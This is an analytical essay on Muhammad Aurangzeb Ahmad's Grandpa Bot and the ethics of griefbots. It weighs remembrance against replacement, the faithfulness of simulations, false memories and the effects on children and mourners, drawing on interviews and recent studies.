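# Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad on the ethics of griefbots and digital afterlives

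## Grandpa Bot and the case for simulation as remembrance

Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad is a computer scientist at the University of Washington who works mostly on machine learning in health care. He grew up in Pakistan and wrote his doctoral thesis at the University of Minnesota on modelling how people behave in online games. Since 2016 he has run Grandpa Bot, a text program that imitates his father, who died in 2013. He made it for his children, who never met their grandfather.

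A griefbot, also called a deathbot, deadbot or thanabot, is a chatbot or avatar that imitates a particular dead person using the messages, recordings and other material that person left behind. In *Generative Ghosts*, a study of how such systems might be designed, Morris and Brubaker (2024) add that someone other than the deceased usually makes the bot after the death, from text the person wrote for other reasons, so that the bereaved can "converse" with the dead. Grandpa Bot fits this description except for the part about the bereaved. Ahmad says in UW Bothell's *Creating digital familial bonds after life* that he made it to let his children get to know a man they never met, and not for grief.

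Other early griefbots came more directly out of mourning. After the entrepreneur Roman Mazurenko died suddenly in November 2015, his friend Eugenia Kuyda built a bot on a neural network fed with more than 30 million lines of Russian text and thousands of their messages, as Krueger and Osler recount in *Communing with the Dead Online* (2022). The journalist James Vlahos recorded dozens of hours of conversation with his father, who had lung cancer, and made a "Dadbot" from the 91,000-word transcript, according to IBTimes UK's *Say hello to Dadbot*. Project December let anyone make a similar bot. It made headlines when Joshua Barbeau used it to chat with a simulation of his fiancée eight years after her death, according to *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025).

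### How Ahmad built it

The idea came to Ahmad when his brother called to say that their father had only days to live. All four of Ahmad's grandparents had died before he was five, and he realised that any children he had would know even less about his father than he knew about his grandparents.

Ahmad had letters, text messages, videos and, most usefully, audio recordings of long conversations with his father. He had not made the recordings with a bot in mind, but UW Bothell reports that many of them resembled interviews. In some, his father told bedtime stories to the older grandchildren. Ahmad explained in a library talk covered by The Chronicle, a Washington State newspaper, that his father spoke Punjabi, so he translated the interviews before feeding them to the program. The children therefore encounter their grandfather's style in English through Ahmad's translation.

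In Love and Radio's podcast *Insufficient Data* (2022), Ahmad described how he built the program. He gathered some data, trained a model and talked to it. When he noticed that something was off, he added data or trained another algorithm and tried again. He doubted he would ever finish. When the program became less like his father, he cut back the branches responsible.

In that episode, the program greets him with an endearment for a child, asks what he had for lunch, and complains mildly about his breakfast habits. At one point it gets stuck and thanks Allah three times, whatever he types. When he mentions that he went to Friday prayers, it tells him to forgive everyone who has wronged him, which his father used to say to him on the phone every Friday in exactly those words.

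The interface is a keyboard and a screen. Ahmad typed for his elder daughter when she was two, and later the children typed for themselves. When the bot has no answer, it gives a stock reply such as "Let me think about it". Spark Dialog's *My Friend the Chatbot* describes the children asking the bot in early 2024 to name its favourite grandchild and getting an evasive answer.

It is only partly clear how far the later versions differ from the first. Around 2017 the prototype could converse on "a limited set of topics", Ahmad said in The Daily Beast's *The Griefbot That Could Change How We Mourn*, and he was exploring how to make it respond to images and to changes in its wider context. A few years later, in AI and Faith's interview *Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad*, he called it lively and at times convincing on certain subjects and plainly a simulation on others. By then he was working on voice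 and finding intonation hard to capture. The University of Minnesota's *CS&E Alum Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad Featured in Discover Magazine and PBS Documentary* (2025) mentions some audio features and trouble getting his father's accent right in both English and Urdu. Yet the bot was still mostly text when Ahmad spoke for FOX 13 Seattle's *WA man creates AI simulations to connect children with older generations*, about twelve years after his father's death, and he hoped to have the voice working by the end of that year.

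The technology behind Grandpa Bot is harder to determine. Spark Dialog describes griefbots, including Grandpa Bot, as built around large language models, the kind of system behind today's general chatbots. But Ahmad started before such models existed, and he told his library audience that his bot is ancient by the standards of the field.

### The argument of 2016

Ahmad presented the idea to other researchers in *After Death: Big Data and the Promise of Resurrection by Proxy* (2016), a paper written for CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. The paper starts from the imitation game, Alan Turing's test in which a machine tries to pass for a person. Ahmad reasoned that with enough information about a person, living or dead, it is possible to impersonate them convincingly. He aimed only to start a discussion, examine whether such a simulation was feasible, and set out the difficulties.

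Ahmad (2016) made the moral case in *How the dearly departed could come back to life*, an essay for the magazine Aeon that circulated widely when it was republished. He starts with the history of mourning. Cultures mourn in different ways, with eulogies, tombs, memorials or a photograph on the nightstand, "but they always do remember and mourn". The means of remembering keep improving. Two hundred years ago most people had no picture of their dead, and until a few decades ago most had no film of them either. Ahmad presents simulation as the next step. In the library talk he also included an earlier step, painted portraits, which only the rich could afford, and called a simulation "just a different type of memory".

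He then argues that a convincing simulation may be easier to make than it sounds, because people readily see agency in things. Eliza, a 1960s program with very little code, persuaded some users that they were talking to a psychotherapist. Ahmad cites Deep Blue in response to the objection that a simulation will never be as rich as the person. The IBM machine beat the world's best chess player by inelegant brute search, without playing like a human champion.

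The chess analogy is weaker than it looks. Both sides in a chess game accept the result, but Ahmad's equivalent of winning is that the simulation passes "the deceased person's version of the Turing test", which only someone who knew the deceased can judge. Ahmad's own children did not know their grandfather, so they have to take the likeness on trust, mostly from Ahmad, who built the simulation.

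Ahmad wants to make possible experiences *of* a dead person, "not necessarily experiences with the deceased", and the rest of the essay depends on this distinction. If that is the only goal, it doesn't matter whether the software is conscious, has a soul, or is in any sense the same person. He calls such questions irrelevant at best and, at worst, a distraction from building anything.

As a conditional, this seems right, since nobody needs a theory of personal identity to look through a photo album. But Ahmad does not always keep to the modest goal. In the same paragraph he describes it as "the experience of interacting with a person who is now deceased", and soon after he raises the possibility that the living are "no longer permanently cut off from the dead". He opens with a scene in which breakfast with a simulated spouse, years after the real one died, is part of an ordinary working day.

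On a charitable reading, the user has an experience *as if* talking with the dead, while knowing that no such conversation is taking place. Ahmad said as much to his library audience: "There's no one on the other side." On this reading, the metaphysics is irrelevant to whether the experience occurs, but much depends on whether the user keeps in mind that the conversation isn't real. The World Economic Forum republished the essay in 2017 as *This is how digital technology could recreate your dead loved ones*, with the breakfast scene and the disclaimer intact.

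### Memento or replacement

Interviewers tend to ask Ahmad about "Be Right Back", an episode of *Black Mirror* from early 2013. Martha, whose partner Ash has died, first messages a chatbot made from his online activity, then speaks with a likeness of him, and eventually lives with a robot copy. Ahmad had not heard of the episode when he conceived his project, and the similarities surprised him. In the AI and Faith interview, he says that Martha looks to the machine as a replacement, whereas he sees it as a way of remembering, "an interactive memento of sorts". He also points out that the main users are his daughters, not him. He wants to give them "a glimpse of who he was", which he distinguishes from giving them a grandfather.

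So the difference between a memento and a substitute lies in use and intention, not in the text on the screen. Friends of Mazurenko wrote to his bot much as Martha writes to Ash, and The MIT Press Reader's *Chatting With the Dead* finds the two sets of exchanges closely alike. The bot told one friend, "I'm OK. A little down." If the same words can serve either purpose, something other than the maker's good intentions has to keep a memento from becoming a substitute.

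In *Digital Souls* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Stokes worries that bots will replace the dead instead of helping the living remember them. He builds on a distinction that Adam Buben drew in 2015. Recollection keeps the living aware of what death has taken from them, while replacement tries to overcome or cover up the loss. Stokes gives two reasons for thinking replacement wrong, which Krueger and Osler set out in detail. The first is that using a dead person's words as a tool for making oneself feel better treats that person as a means and not as an end, roughly in Kant's sense. The second is that replacement insults the dead person by implying that they only ever filled a role that something else could fill. Stokes compares a memorial profile to a stuffed pet, and a bot to a new animal of the same breed given the old one's name, though he calls the comparison "perhaps ill-advised".

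Stokes wrote that people may forget "in effect" that someone is dead, which they can do by letting a bot take over the dead person's jobs while still remembering the funeral. Spark Dialog takes this too literally when it summarises Stokes as fearing that users will come to believe the death is not real. Buben (2025), in *Digital Replacement of the Dead*, argues that this reading misses the main point.

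Setting aside the metaphysical question of whether a griefbot is in any sense the dead person does not help Ahmad's argument here, because Buben sets it aside too. Buben sees replacement as a problem in how the living relate to the dead, which arises whatever the answer to that question.

Grandpa Bot probably fares better than most griefbots under Buben's criticism. He defines replacement as filling a role that a death has vacated, and Ahmad's daughters never had their grandfather in their lives. The bot can hardly cover up a loss that they did not feel. But Ahmad also told AI and Faith that he hopes the bot "may occasionally help my daughters navigate their lives". Buben names advice as one of the goods people might extract from the dead, and a memento does not normally give advice. Ahmad's stated aim is recollection, but this hope goes a little beyond it.

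The comparison with photographs has a similar problem, because a photograph is fixed while a bot answers. The Daily Beast reports Ahmad's view that griefbots would digitise the one-way conversations people already have with their dead, for instance at a graveside. Morris and Brubaker agree that such conversations are common and generally healthy, but add that "the dead do not typically respond". The mourner imagines the reply, and nobody knows what changes when a machine supplies it. Buben attributes all of the added risk to this interactivity.

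It is also the source of the added value. Ahmad could have told his children the same stories himself, but he thinks they ask the bot things they would not have asked him, and that its answers lead to further questions. An album cannot answer them. So the feature that makes Grandpa Bot better than a photograph for his purpose is the one that Stokes and Buben worry about, and the historical series does not show whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

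Krueger and Osler give the best defence of Ahmad's side, though they do not discuss him. They grant that a bot differs from a grave or a picture because it replies at once, in a familiar tone, and users can carry it around all day. But they find the reciprocity thin, since the bot has no life outside the conversation to bring to it, and users can feel this. On their account, users are closer to make-believe than to self-deception, and the practice may support a changed relationship with the dead that is neither pure recollection nor replacement. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) takes the same view of Kuyda, who is not fooled into thinking that she has reached Mazurenko beyond the grave.

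Ahmad has recently moved towards a similar idea. In the announcement for *Doppelgängers*, a UC Davis talk, he asks whether chatbots might count as a literary form. The simulation of his father draws its replies from a "bounded corpus". Its identity depends on repeated interpretation, much as readers and adapters sustain a character in a novel, and readers can be moved by such a character without expecting to meet them.

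Buben doubts that the make-believe will last. The thinness that Krueger and Osler describe was partly due to the software of 2022, and better systems will seem more convincingly to have lives of their own. People also get lazy. He cites a mourner who said that writing to a dead friend on Facebook brought no "immediate reminder that he's gone", even though the page was static. Stokes tentatively suggests building in glitches that remind users what they are talking to. Ahmad has done something similar by having his bot refuse to answer certain questions.

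### Speaking of the dead and speaking as them

Morris and Brubaker offer a more practical way to classify Grandpa Bot. They coin the term "generative ghost" for an AI agent that represents a dead person, can produce new content in character, and might even act on that person's behalf. They sort the design choices along seven dimensions, which include whether the person or a third party made the ghost, whether it started running before or after the death, whether there is one ghost or several, whether it stays as the person was or keeps changing, whether it has a physical or virtual body, and whether it represents a human or, say, a pet. Grandpa Bot is easy to place on most of these. Ahmad made it after his father's death, there is only one, it has no body, and he chose not to give it information that his father would not have known.

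The remaining dimension is the closest to Ahmad's distinction between two prepositions. In their vocabulary, a *reincarnation* engages with the user as if it were the dead person, while a *representation* engages as something that stands for that person. Small signs distinguish the two: whether the bot says "I" and uses the present tense, what name it goes by, and whether it may claim to be alive or to have a soul.

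Grandpa Bot shows a mix of these signs. Its name marks it as a bot, but in conversation it calls itself "I" throughout, and in the Love and Radio exchanges it says it is retired, misses its mother's roti and had chicken for lunch. Ahmad means to provide an experience *of* his father, but he has chosen an interface that talks as though it were an experience *with* him. This is consistent, because his distinction concerns what is really happening, while theirs concerns how the bot presents itself. But the interface does little to support his distinction, so he has to teach it to his children separately.

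In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) compared a bot that spoke as a dead person with one that spoke about them, like a family archivist. Sixteen adults who had lost someone close spent about twenty minutes with each bot. GPT-4 wrote the replies, and a human operator checked them and pasted them into a chat window. Several participants began calling the archivist "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it had introduced itself. One asked it, as if it were his grandfather, whether he was on the right path. It answered in the third person, and he remarked that the answer sounded like his grandfather. No participant treated the first-person bot as a narrator.

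The study was small and involved a single sitting, and all the participants had volunteered to try a bot of someone they mourned, so its findings may not apply to children who never knew the man. Still, it is the most direct evidence there is on Ahmad's distinction, and the evidence is mixed. Users tend to move from *of* towards *with*, whatever the designer intends, but they can talk to the bot as the dead person without believing that it is that person. "I don't see this chatbot as a person, but I still say 'you,'" one participant said, roughly as Krueger and Osler would predict.

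Young children are the obvious case in which that belief might give way, and Ahmad draws a line there. Asked whether he would let his daughters meet an embodied version of their grandfather, he told AI and Faith that text, voice and a body all belong to his continuum of memory-keeping but differ by "orders of magnitude". Embodiment seemed to him the logical next step, but he was reluctant because a body might give people, especially young children, the false impression that they were dealing with the real person. He said he might change his mind once his daughters were much older. Morris and Brubaker share this concern, and list physical embodiment among the choices most likely to persuade a mourner that the ghost really is the deceased.

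The University of Minnesota reports that Ahmad still hopes to develop a digital avatar of his father eventually. But his reason for waiting is hard to reconcile with the 2016 essay, which treated questions of identity as irrelevant at best. They may be irrelevant to an adult who knows what the program is, but a small child first has to work out whether it is really Grandpa. By being cautious about giving the bot a body, Ahmad concedes that the child's answer depends partly on the design.

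## Whether the simulation is faithful, and what it does to memory

A child who knows that a griefbot is only a program simulating her grandfather can still form a wrong idea of him. Whether she does depends partly on how faithful the griefbot is, and "faithful" can mean at least three things: that he said these sentences, that he would have said them, or that the bot shows the whole man and not just the side one relative knew. A griefbot can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

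### What he said and what he might have said

In the Love and Radio episode, the bot tells Ahmad about a lunch that is either made up or borrowed from some other day, which matters little. A few lines later, he asks whether it ever wishes to go back to Pakistan. It says no, because its children live here, and adds that "America is like a sweet prison." This remark matters more because it could be passed down as family history. Nothing on the screen shows whether Ahmad's father said it or the program assembled it, so a granddaughter who repeats it in thirty years may be quoting software without knowing it.

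Fredbot avoids this problem because it is a selective bot, one that answers only with sentences the person actually wrote or said. It is based on Fredric Kurzweil, a conductor who escaped Vienna after the Nazis arrived and died in New York in 1970. His son Ray, the futurist, kept his letters, lecture notes and journals in storage for about fifty years. In 2018 Ray and his daughter Amy digitised the writing and built the bot. Amy was born after Fred died, so she came to Fredbot much as Ahmad's daughters came to Grandpa Bot. She and Daniel Story describe the project in an Aeon essay (Kurzweil and Story, *Chatbots of the dead*).

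With a selective bot, someone can in principle trace every reply to a document. But the bot has no material on subjects the person never wrote about, and a genuine sentence can still mislead when it is used to answer a question the person was never asked. For example, if Fred once wrote "I would advise against it" about a concert booking, the bot could wrongly present that as his opinion of his granddaughter's career.

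A generative bot composes new sentences, so it can converse about almost anything, but it tends to lose the voice of the person it imitates. A journalist writing in Scientific American (2025) chatted with a generative bot of an old man born in an Algiers slum in 1927. It used the phrase "the Parkinson's that plagued my later years", which sounds like a news story. According to the article, a system that has learned from everybody can end up sounding like no one in particular.

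A griefbot can also produce something much worse than a cliché. Sixth Tone's *Looking for Closure, a Grandson Built a Ghost in the Machine* follows Yu Jialin, a Chinese software engineer who built a griefbot of his grandfather. His grandmother asked him to tell the bot that the family was fine and ask how things were in the other world. The bot replied that it was fine too, and asked whether she wanted to "come and play".

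Grandpa Bot seems to fall between the two designs. The Friday advice about forgiveness occurs several times in the data, and the bot repeats it more or less verbatim. The Chronicle reports that Ahmad also told his library audience he had put in answers that he and his father had discussed. So a reply might be a recorded sentence, Ahmad's reconstruction of an old conversation, or something the program composed. Anything from the Punjabi interviews is also Ahmad's translation.

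Nobody can check what a dead person would have said. The usual judge is someone who loved them, and Manning and colleagues found that such people judge a bot mostly by whether it sounds like the person. One participant tried a bot of his stepfather that got the man's background right but opened with a greeting his stepfather would never have used. "That's not him anymore," the participant said, and he could not get back into the conversation. Another accepted "mija" from a bot of her grandmother but not its other Spanish phrases. But a third participant was moved by a line asking whether she was taking care of her own heart, and wondered where the bot had got it. The researchers had given the model only a short description of each person, so the line was very probably an invention.

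Relatives may therefore object when a bot doesn't sound like the dead person but tolerate its factual errors. This complicates Ahmad's idea of a Turing test for the dead, because a bot could pass by using the right endearments while inventing details of the person's life.

### Whose father

Even if every sentence were genuine, the bot could still misrepresent Ahmad's father. Ahmad told UW Bothell that his three siblings, all much older, remember "a typical strict South Asian dad of the 1950s", but the father he knew was easygoing, closer to an American hippie. He built the bot on the father he knew, and says it does not represent his father's whole life.

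Both pictures could be accurate, since parents change and treat a youngest child differently. But the most useful material for Grandpa Bot was recordings of the father talking to his youngest child, so the data, like Ahmad's judgement, is skewed towards that relationship. Recordings also leave out parts of a person's life. Ahmad told Spark Dialog that some of his favourite memories are of evenings when he and his father sat side by side, silently reading their own books.

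More sources can make a simulation more faithful. Yu had always thought his grandfather took no interest in politics. Then his grandmother gave him letters his grandfather had written in his thirties, full of criticism of the government and rather helpless compliments to her. Yu compared the discovery to learning that a boring colleague works as a DJ at night.

Someone has to decide how to combine the sources for a griefbot. Julia Stoyanovich, a data scientist at New York University, told Sixth Tone that the way a builder maps and integrates data "can be very arbitrary", and that repeating the process the next day might give an entirely different result. If Ahmad combined his siblings' memories with his own, the simulated father might be moderately strict and moderately relaxed, unlike the man any of them remembered.

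Stoyanovich also said that a bot of one person should have different versions for different users, to protect privacy. What a man told his wife, for example, should not reach his grandson. Her suggestion suits the siblings as well. Kurzweil and Story go further and argue that there is no best or definitive perspective on a person for a bot to represent. They imagine someone making two bots of the same grandfather, one focused on his humour and the other on his experience of war.

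This seems right, but with separate versions each relative gets back only the father they already knew, and nobody is surprised as Yu was. It would help if family members at least tried one another's versions. Ahmad's siblings and mother were the people best placed to object to his prototype. Around 2017 he told The Daily Beast that he had not yet shown it to his siblings, and in the Love and Radio episode he had not shown it to his mother, although his wife urged him to.

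### Correcting and flattering

Ahmad says he struggles daily with keeping the simulation faithful to his father. Besides keeping out what his father would not have known, he prunes the program when it drifts. The Love and Radio interviewer, whose own parents were dead, asked whether such drift might corrupt Ahmad's memory of his father. Ahmad replied that this would always be a challenge, but that he was "sufficiently protective".

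He is also wary of other people having this power. In the 2016 essay, Ahmad imagined people swapping a petulant uncle for a more entertaining simulation with the "bothersome traits simply deleted". He told AI and Faith that people could edit a simulation into a "perfect" spouse or parent, and he worried that they would then neglect the living.

Someone correcting a griefbot and someone idealizing it both remove replies that don't fit. The difference, if there is one, is whether those replies conflict with the evidence about the dead person or with the editor's wishes. One could ask whether the editor ever removes something flattering, or restores something unwelcome because a letter or a sibling supports it. Ahmad's published examples don't settle this. He presumably means to be accurate, but he also told AI and Faith that he hopes the bot will let his daughters "form positive ideas" of their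 grandfather, and a bot that portrayed a strict father of the 1950s might not serve that hope so well.

In practice the two motives mix. Yu cut the invitation to the afterlife before showing his grandmother the video. His grandfather would surely never have said it, so the cut corrected the video, but Yu made it to spare her feelings and would probably have cut an equally hurtful remark that was true.

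*Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) gives the fullest account of how users do this, based on interviews with 26 people in China. Each had talked with a griefbot for at least a month, mostly on Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot. One woman told her bot, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way", which is pruning in Ahmad's sense. She also said she would gradually forget his stern side because she didn't want him to become like that. Another interviewee left family shame out of the material from the start. A man whose bot forgot things attributed this to his uncle's age and didn't correct the errors. Li and Lan conclude that users build an idealised figure, though their interviewees were recruited through social media and mostly liked the technology.

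Kurzweil and Story are less worried about these problems. They see the bot as a prop for imagination, much like an actor who has studied a part, and they would judge a saccharine bot the way they would judge a sentimental biopic. That standard is sensible for users who chose to have a bot play the part, but Ahmad's daughters did not make that choice.

Pruning also works only as long as the bot doesn't change Ahmad's memories, because he prunes by comparing the bot with what he remembers.

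### A memory in the wrong language

In *Confabulation Machines* (May 2025), Ahmad describes a false memory of his own. His father gave him the same advice in Punjabi every Friday, but Ahmad entered it into the bot in English. After years of using the bot, he remembered his father saying it in English.

This is probably the advice about forgiveness, and Ahmad may have been making the mistake for some time. When the English lines appear on his screen in the Love and Radio episode, he calls them "the same exact words", which they can't be if his father spoke in Punjabi. His daughters were three and one at the time, which dates the recording to about 2019, some six years before he wrote about the mistake. Perhaps he only meant that the translation was close.

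Ahmad wrote the code, did the translating and knew what language his father spoke, yet he still lost track of where a memory came from. The bot was not necessarily responsible. Translating the advice himself, or repeating it in English to at least one interviewer, might have had the same effect. With one person and no record of what he remembered before 2016, nobody can separate these causes. The case is also not evidence that a bot can plant a memory of an event that never happened, since the advice was real and only its language changed. It does reveal a problem for pruning, because Ahmad would have no reason to cut a sentence that now matched his memory.

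The available controlled evidence concerns pictures. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) tested 200 American adults. The team, which included Elizabeth Loftus, who pioneered research on false memory, presented the work at the CHI conference in 2025. Participants looked through 24 photographs for two minutes, played Pac-Man for two minutes, and then saw a second set, which differed across four randomly assigned groups of fifty. One group saw the same photographs again. Another saw a set in which AI had altered twelve of them, for instance by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. The other two groups saw five-second AI videos, one group's made from the original photographs and the other's from the altered set. Everyone then answered questions about the *original* pictures, with wrong answers counted as false memories, and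 rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| Second set | False memories (of 12) | Compared with control | Confidence in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs (control) | 2.27 | 1× | 4.54 |
| Videos of original photographs | 2.84 | 1.25× | 4.38 |
| AI-altered photographs | 3.77 | 1.67× | 5.03 |
| Videos of altered photographs | 4.64 | 2.05× | 5.41 |

Both groups that saw altered material made significantly more errors than the control group. The control group still got more than two answers in twelve wrong, so some of these "false memories" are ordinary forgetting or guesswork. All the second sets carried a label saying that AI had enhanced the images. The label did not prevent the effect, but the experiment can't show whether the label weakened it, because no group went without one.

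It is hard to say how much of this carries over to Grandpa Bot. The participants were recalling strangers' photographs from a few minutes earlier, whereas a mourner has years of memories and cares deeply about them. That might protect the memories, or it might make a pleasing false detail harder to reject. The participants' exposure also lasted minutes rather than years, and longer exposure would probably distort memory more. The researchers did not test text or changes that people make themselves, but they suspect that people who edit their own pictures may eventually forget having done so, which is close to what happened to Ahmad.

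The MIT Media Lab summarises two related experiments that are closer to griefbots because they used chatbots. In one, 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, five of them misleading. Those questioned by a generative chatbot formed over three times as many false memories as the control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who took a survey. Their number of false memories had not fallen a week later. In the other experiment, with 180 people, discussing an article with a misleading chatbot distorted memory more than reading a misleading summary. In both experiments, though, the researchers introduced the falsehoods deliberately.

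A generative griefbot could give a user false memories without anyone planting them. One woman whom Li and Lan interviewed showed an old photograph to a bot simulating her grandmother. The bot replied that the day had been windy, and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman didn't remember this. She wondered whether she had forgotten it or the program had invented it, and the only person who could have told her was dead. She did not yet have a false memory, but a doubt like hers might grow into one. Years of using a generative bot will probably change some of what a user remembers, though nobody has measured how much.

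Ahmad counters that synthetic memories may still comfort people, provided they are openly synthetic. Another of Li and Lan's interviewees gives this some support. She felt that the bot of her grandmother was forgiving her for having once thought that death might be a release. "I know it is not real," she said, and she felt better anyway. But people may forget where a memory came from, even if they knew when it formed. Ahmad knew exactly where his English sentence came from, and that did not prevent his confusion. A written record would be safer than a disclaimer. Kurzweil and Story imagine a bot that links to scans of the original documents, which would at least let users go back and check.

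Lucy Osler, who with Joel Krueger has defended griefbots as a kind of make-believe, told Spark Dialog she worries that a bot may take on a life of its own, so that people misremember the person they loved and remember their exchanges with the bot instead. Ahmad can compare the program with decades of memories of his real father, but his daughters have no memories of their grandfather for it to displace. They may remember Grandpa Bot accurately and still have a mistaken idea of the man. To find that out, they would have to ask someone who knew him, such as their father's older siblings, who would describe a stricter man.

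## Effects on grief, children and relationships with the living

Ahmad's daughters never knew the man that Grandpa Bot imitates, so they never had to grieve for him. Most people who try a griefbot knew the dead person, and some are still in the first months of grief. A bot that comforts a widow might confuse a small child, so evidence about mourners is of little use for predicting the effects on descendants. Evidence about either group is also of little use for predicting the effects on a society in which nearly everyone keeps a simulated relative to talk to. Ahmad built his bot for descendants, but he worries most about such a society.

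The first person to use the bot, though, was a mourner, namely Ahmad himself.

### The maker as mourner

Ahmad first tried the model in 2016, about three years after his father's death, and its realism overwhelmed him. He told UW Bothell that at times he had to turn the computer off and walk away, and that he then made "a deliberate decision to emotionally distance" himself. The replies affected him even though he had written the code and chosen the data, and so understood better than any other user could how the model produced them.

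A milder version of this happened during the Love and Radio recording. When the bot repeated his father's Friday advice, Ahmad said that at such moments you have to remind yourself it isn't real. The interviewer asked whether the program was fooling him, and he answered, "At least temporarily, yes." He felt excited to hear what his father would have said, but also felt a sense of loss. The interviewer then mentioned his own late mother's diary, which he rarely opens, and only to grieve, and asked whether Ahmad used the bot that way. Ahmad was inclined to say no but allowed that he might be doing so unconsciously.

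Ahmad's statement that the bot is not for grief is true of its purpose, but he told AI and Faith that the project, like the story in "Be Right Back", began with a personal loss and an attempt to cope with it. The Daily Beast had earlier presented him as wanting to transform mourning by making it interactive.

Ahmad's main safeguard is to have Grandpa Bot answer "I love you" by saying there is insufficient data. He calls this a fail-safe and wants it to remind users that the system is not real. He regards simulations as memorials, which should not take precedence over living people. He chose the moment well, since users may want affection in return. One woman in the study by Manning and colleagues complained that her bot felt dry because it never said anything like "I love you more".

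There is some evidence that such interruptions work. Li and Lan found that when a bot forgot something or answered illogically, users often came out of the conversation and reconsidered what was real. But another interviewee was overwhelmed when a bot of her grandmother said it wanted to hug her, then apologised that it could only do so "in emptiness". She apologised in return, though the bot's disclaimer was as clear as Ahmad's.

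Ahmad's version of the reply probably avoids this because it drops his father's voice and sounds like a machine. But it addresses only part of the problem, since the same bot greets him with a father's endearments. It may also be a poor reply for a small child, who could take it to mean that her grandfather is unsure whether he loves her.

When he made the recording, Ahmad had not yet shown the bot to his mother. He thought she would very likely cry, and he knew she tries to hide her emotions for her children's sake. He said he should share it with the family eventually, though he found "obligation" too strong a word.

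Ahmad also imagined his mother asking what such a system was for. He said that for many people, "especially more traditional people", someone who is gone is gone, and "Maybe you'll meet them in the next life." In his 2016 essay, he had called the promise of reunion one of religion's great appeals. Believers who expect that reunion may have little use for an imitation of it.

This was a guess about his mother, and it can't be taken to represent Muslims or believers in general. A griefbot also fits naturally into some traditions. *Digital eternity*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, describes China's yearly tomb-sweeping ceremony, where families customarily tell their dead relatives about their year. Some families now bring moving avatars of those relatives that can answer them.

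### A grandfather in the computer

The Chronicle reports that Ahmad told the library audience his daughters thought for a time that their grandfather lived in the computer. Later they decided that he lived both there and in heaven, and they sometimes asked the bot to pass on a message to him in heaven. Ahmad also had to explain why Grandpa couldn't visit their classrooms.

The children's first theory was reasonable, given what they had seen. During the pandemic the younger girl, then two, knew one of her aunts only through a smartphone, and she was astonished to learn that the aunt existed outside it. The aunt turned out to be a real person somewhere else, but the grandfather on the screen did not. The messages to heaven look like progress, because a child who asks the bot to carry a message to her grandfather has begun to distinguish between the two.

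By first grade, the elder daughter could explain in a school project that generative AI can be creative but makes mistakes. Ahmad says both girls now understand that the bot is not their grandfather but talks like him. He compares this to how they stopped believing their teddy bears were alive. He jokes that he is the only one in the family who still treats the bot as a real person, which annoys the children.

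Ahmad calls the experiment a success. One of his reasons is that his children are more aware of death than others their age, having grown up with a subject that people around them rarely discuss.

All of this comes from one family, as described by the man who built the bot, and it is hard to know what the bot contributed. As his teddy bear comparison suggests, children generally stop treating objects as alive as they get older. His daughters' progress shows at most that the bot did not prevent it. Their ease with death may come more from their father's willingness to discuss it than from the software. He was also a computer scientist who could answer "Is Grandpa bot real?" and wanted them to know the truth. A grieving parent who half wished the answer were yes might answer differently.

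### Keeping a bond or blocking a loss

Supporters of griefbots for mourners usually start from the idea of continuing bonds. In 1996 the grief researchers Klass, Silverman and Nickman argued that mourners normally keep a relationship with the dead and go on renegotiating what the loss means. An older view, often credited to Freud, held that the bereaved should detach themselves from the dead to form new attachments. On the continuing bonds view, someone who still talks to a dead husband after ten years has not necessarily failed to grieve.

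Krueger and Osler argue that a death takes away certain "habits of intimacy", and they discuss three. One is conversation, such as going over the day with a partner, which helps people interpret what happened to them. Another is the regulation of emotion, as when a friend calms someone down or gives them courage. Part of the cruelty of grief is that the person who would have helped most is the one who died. The third is shared time, the feeling of living alongside someone. A bot that answers in a familiar style might restore a little of each. One friend of Roman Mazurenko vented to his bot about work, and another asked it for advice and felt he was getting to know Mazurenko better. Krueger and Osler think that even knowing the bot is available may steady some people.

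Ahmad's Friday phone call with his father was one such habit, and the bot keeps part of it going. His daughters had no such habits with their grandfather, so the bot has none to restore for them. Any bond they form with him through it will be new, and the research on continuing bonds does not address whether a simulation is a good way to begin one.

Krueger and Osler claim only that bots may help some people. Much of their evidence comes from a single news article about one bot, which quotes Mazurenko's friends and mother. They also take seriously the possibility that bots could interfere with grieving. Grief is painful, but most people would not want to feel nothing when someone they love dies. The philosopher Michael Cholbi adds that people partly understand who they are through others, so grieving is also a way of working out how to live without the person. A bot that dulls the loss could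 postpone this process.

A griefbot might also damage the user's bond with the dead person. The Common Reader's *My Mother the Griefbot* mentions a woman who used to talk to her dead father in her head. After a session with a bot of him, she no longer could. This is only one woman's report, but it counts against the continuing-bonds argument in particular, because she already had the kind of bond a griefbot is supposed to support and lost it by using one.

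A further objection is that a griefbot cannot continue a relationship with the dead. Cambridge University Press' *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?*, a summary of a philosophy paper, argues that a relationship lasts only as long as the people in it, and that a human being cannot persist as a chatbot. This seems right, but it is a weaker objection than it might appear, because Krueger and Osler think the mourner's bond is with the dead person and the bot is a tool for maintaining it. The summary also accepts that a bot might still offer advice, companionship and support in grief. The risks it lists include opportunity costs, meaning whatever the user might have been doing instead.

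### What users report

Research on actual users is recent and small. For a 2023 CHI conference paper, Xygkou and colleagues interviewed mourners about their use of chatbots. Li and Lan cite the paper among studies that found griefbots can give mourners a sense of unconditional presence and a private place to talk.

Li and Lan's interviewees were aged 17 to 40 and had used a griefbot for up to two years. Half were simulating a grandparent. Most reported emotional relief, and one woman called her griefbot a crutch that could hold her up for a moment. Their reasons often had to do with other people. One young woman had told a friend how she felt about her grandfather's death, and the friend replied, "What's done is done". Users also feared exhausting the people around them, whereas a bot is available at any hour and cannot get tired of the subject.

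Many were wary of it too. A man who had made a bot of his friend feared becoming attached to it and being hurt again. Others grew uncomfortable when they sensed that the bot was beginning to replace living people. Li and Lan think the practice is healthiest when the bot supplements other support and users keep some distance from it. They worry about people who find it hard to stop or use the bot to avoid facing the death.

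These findings are probably biased in favor of griefbots, because the study required at least a month's use and so excluded anyone who tried one briefly, disliked it and stopped. Li and Lan did not measure grief or compare users with other mourners, and they say the long-term clinical effects remain unclear.

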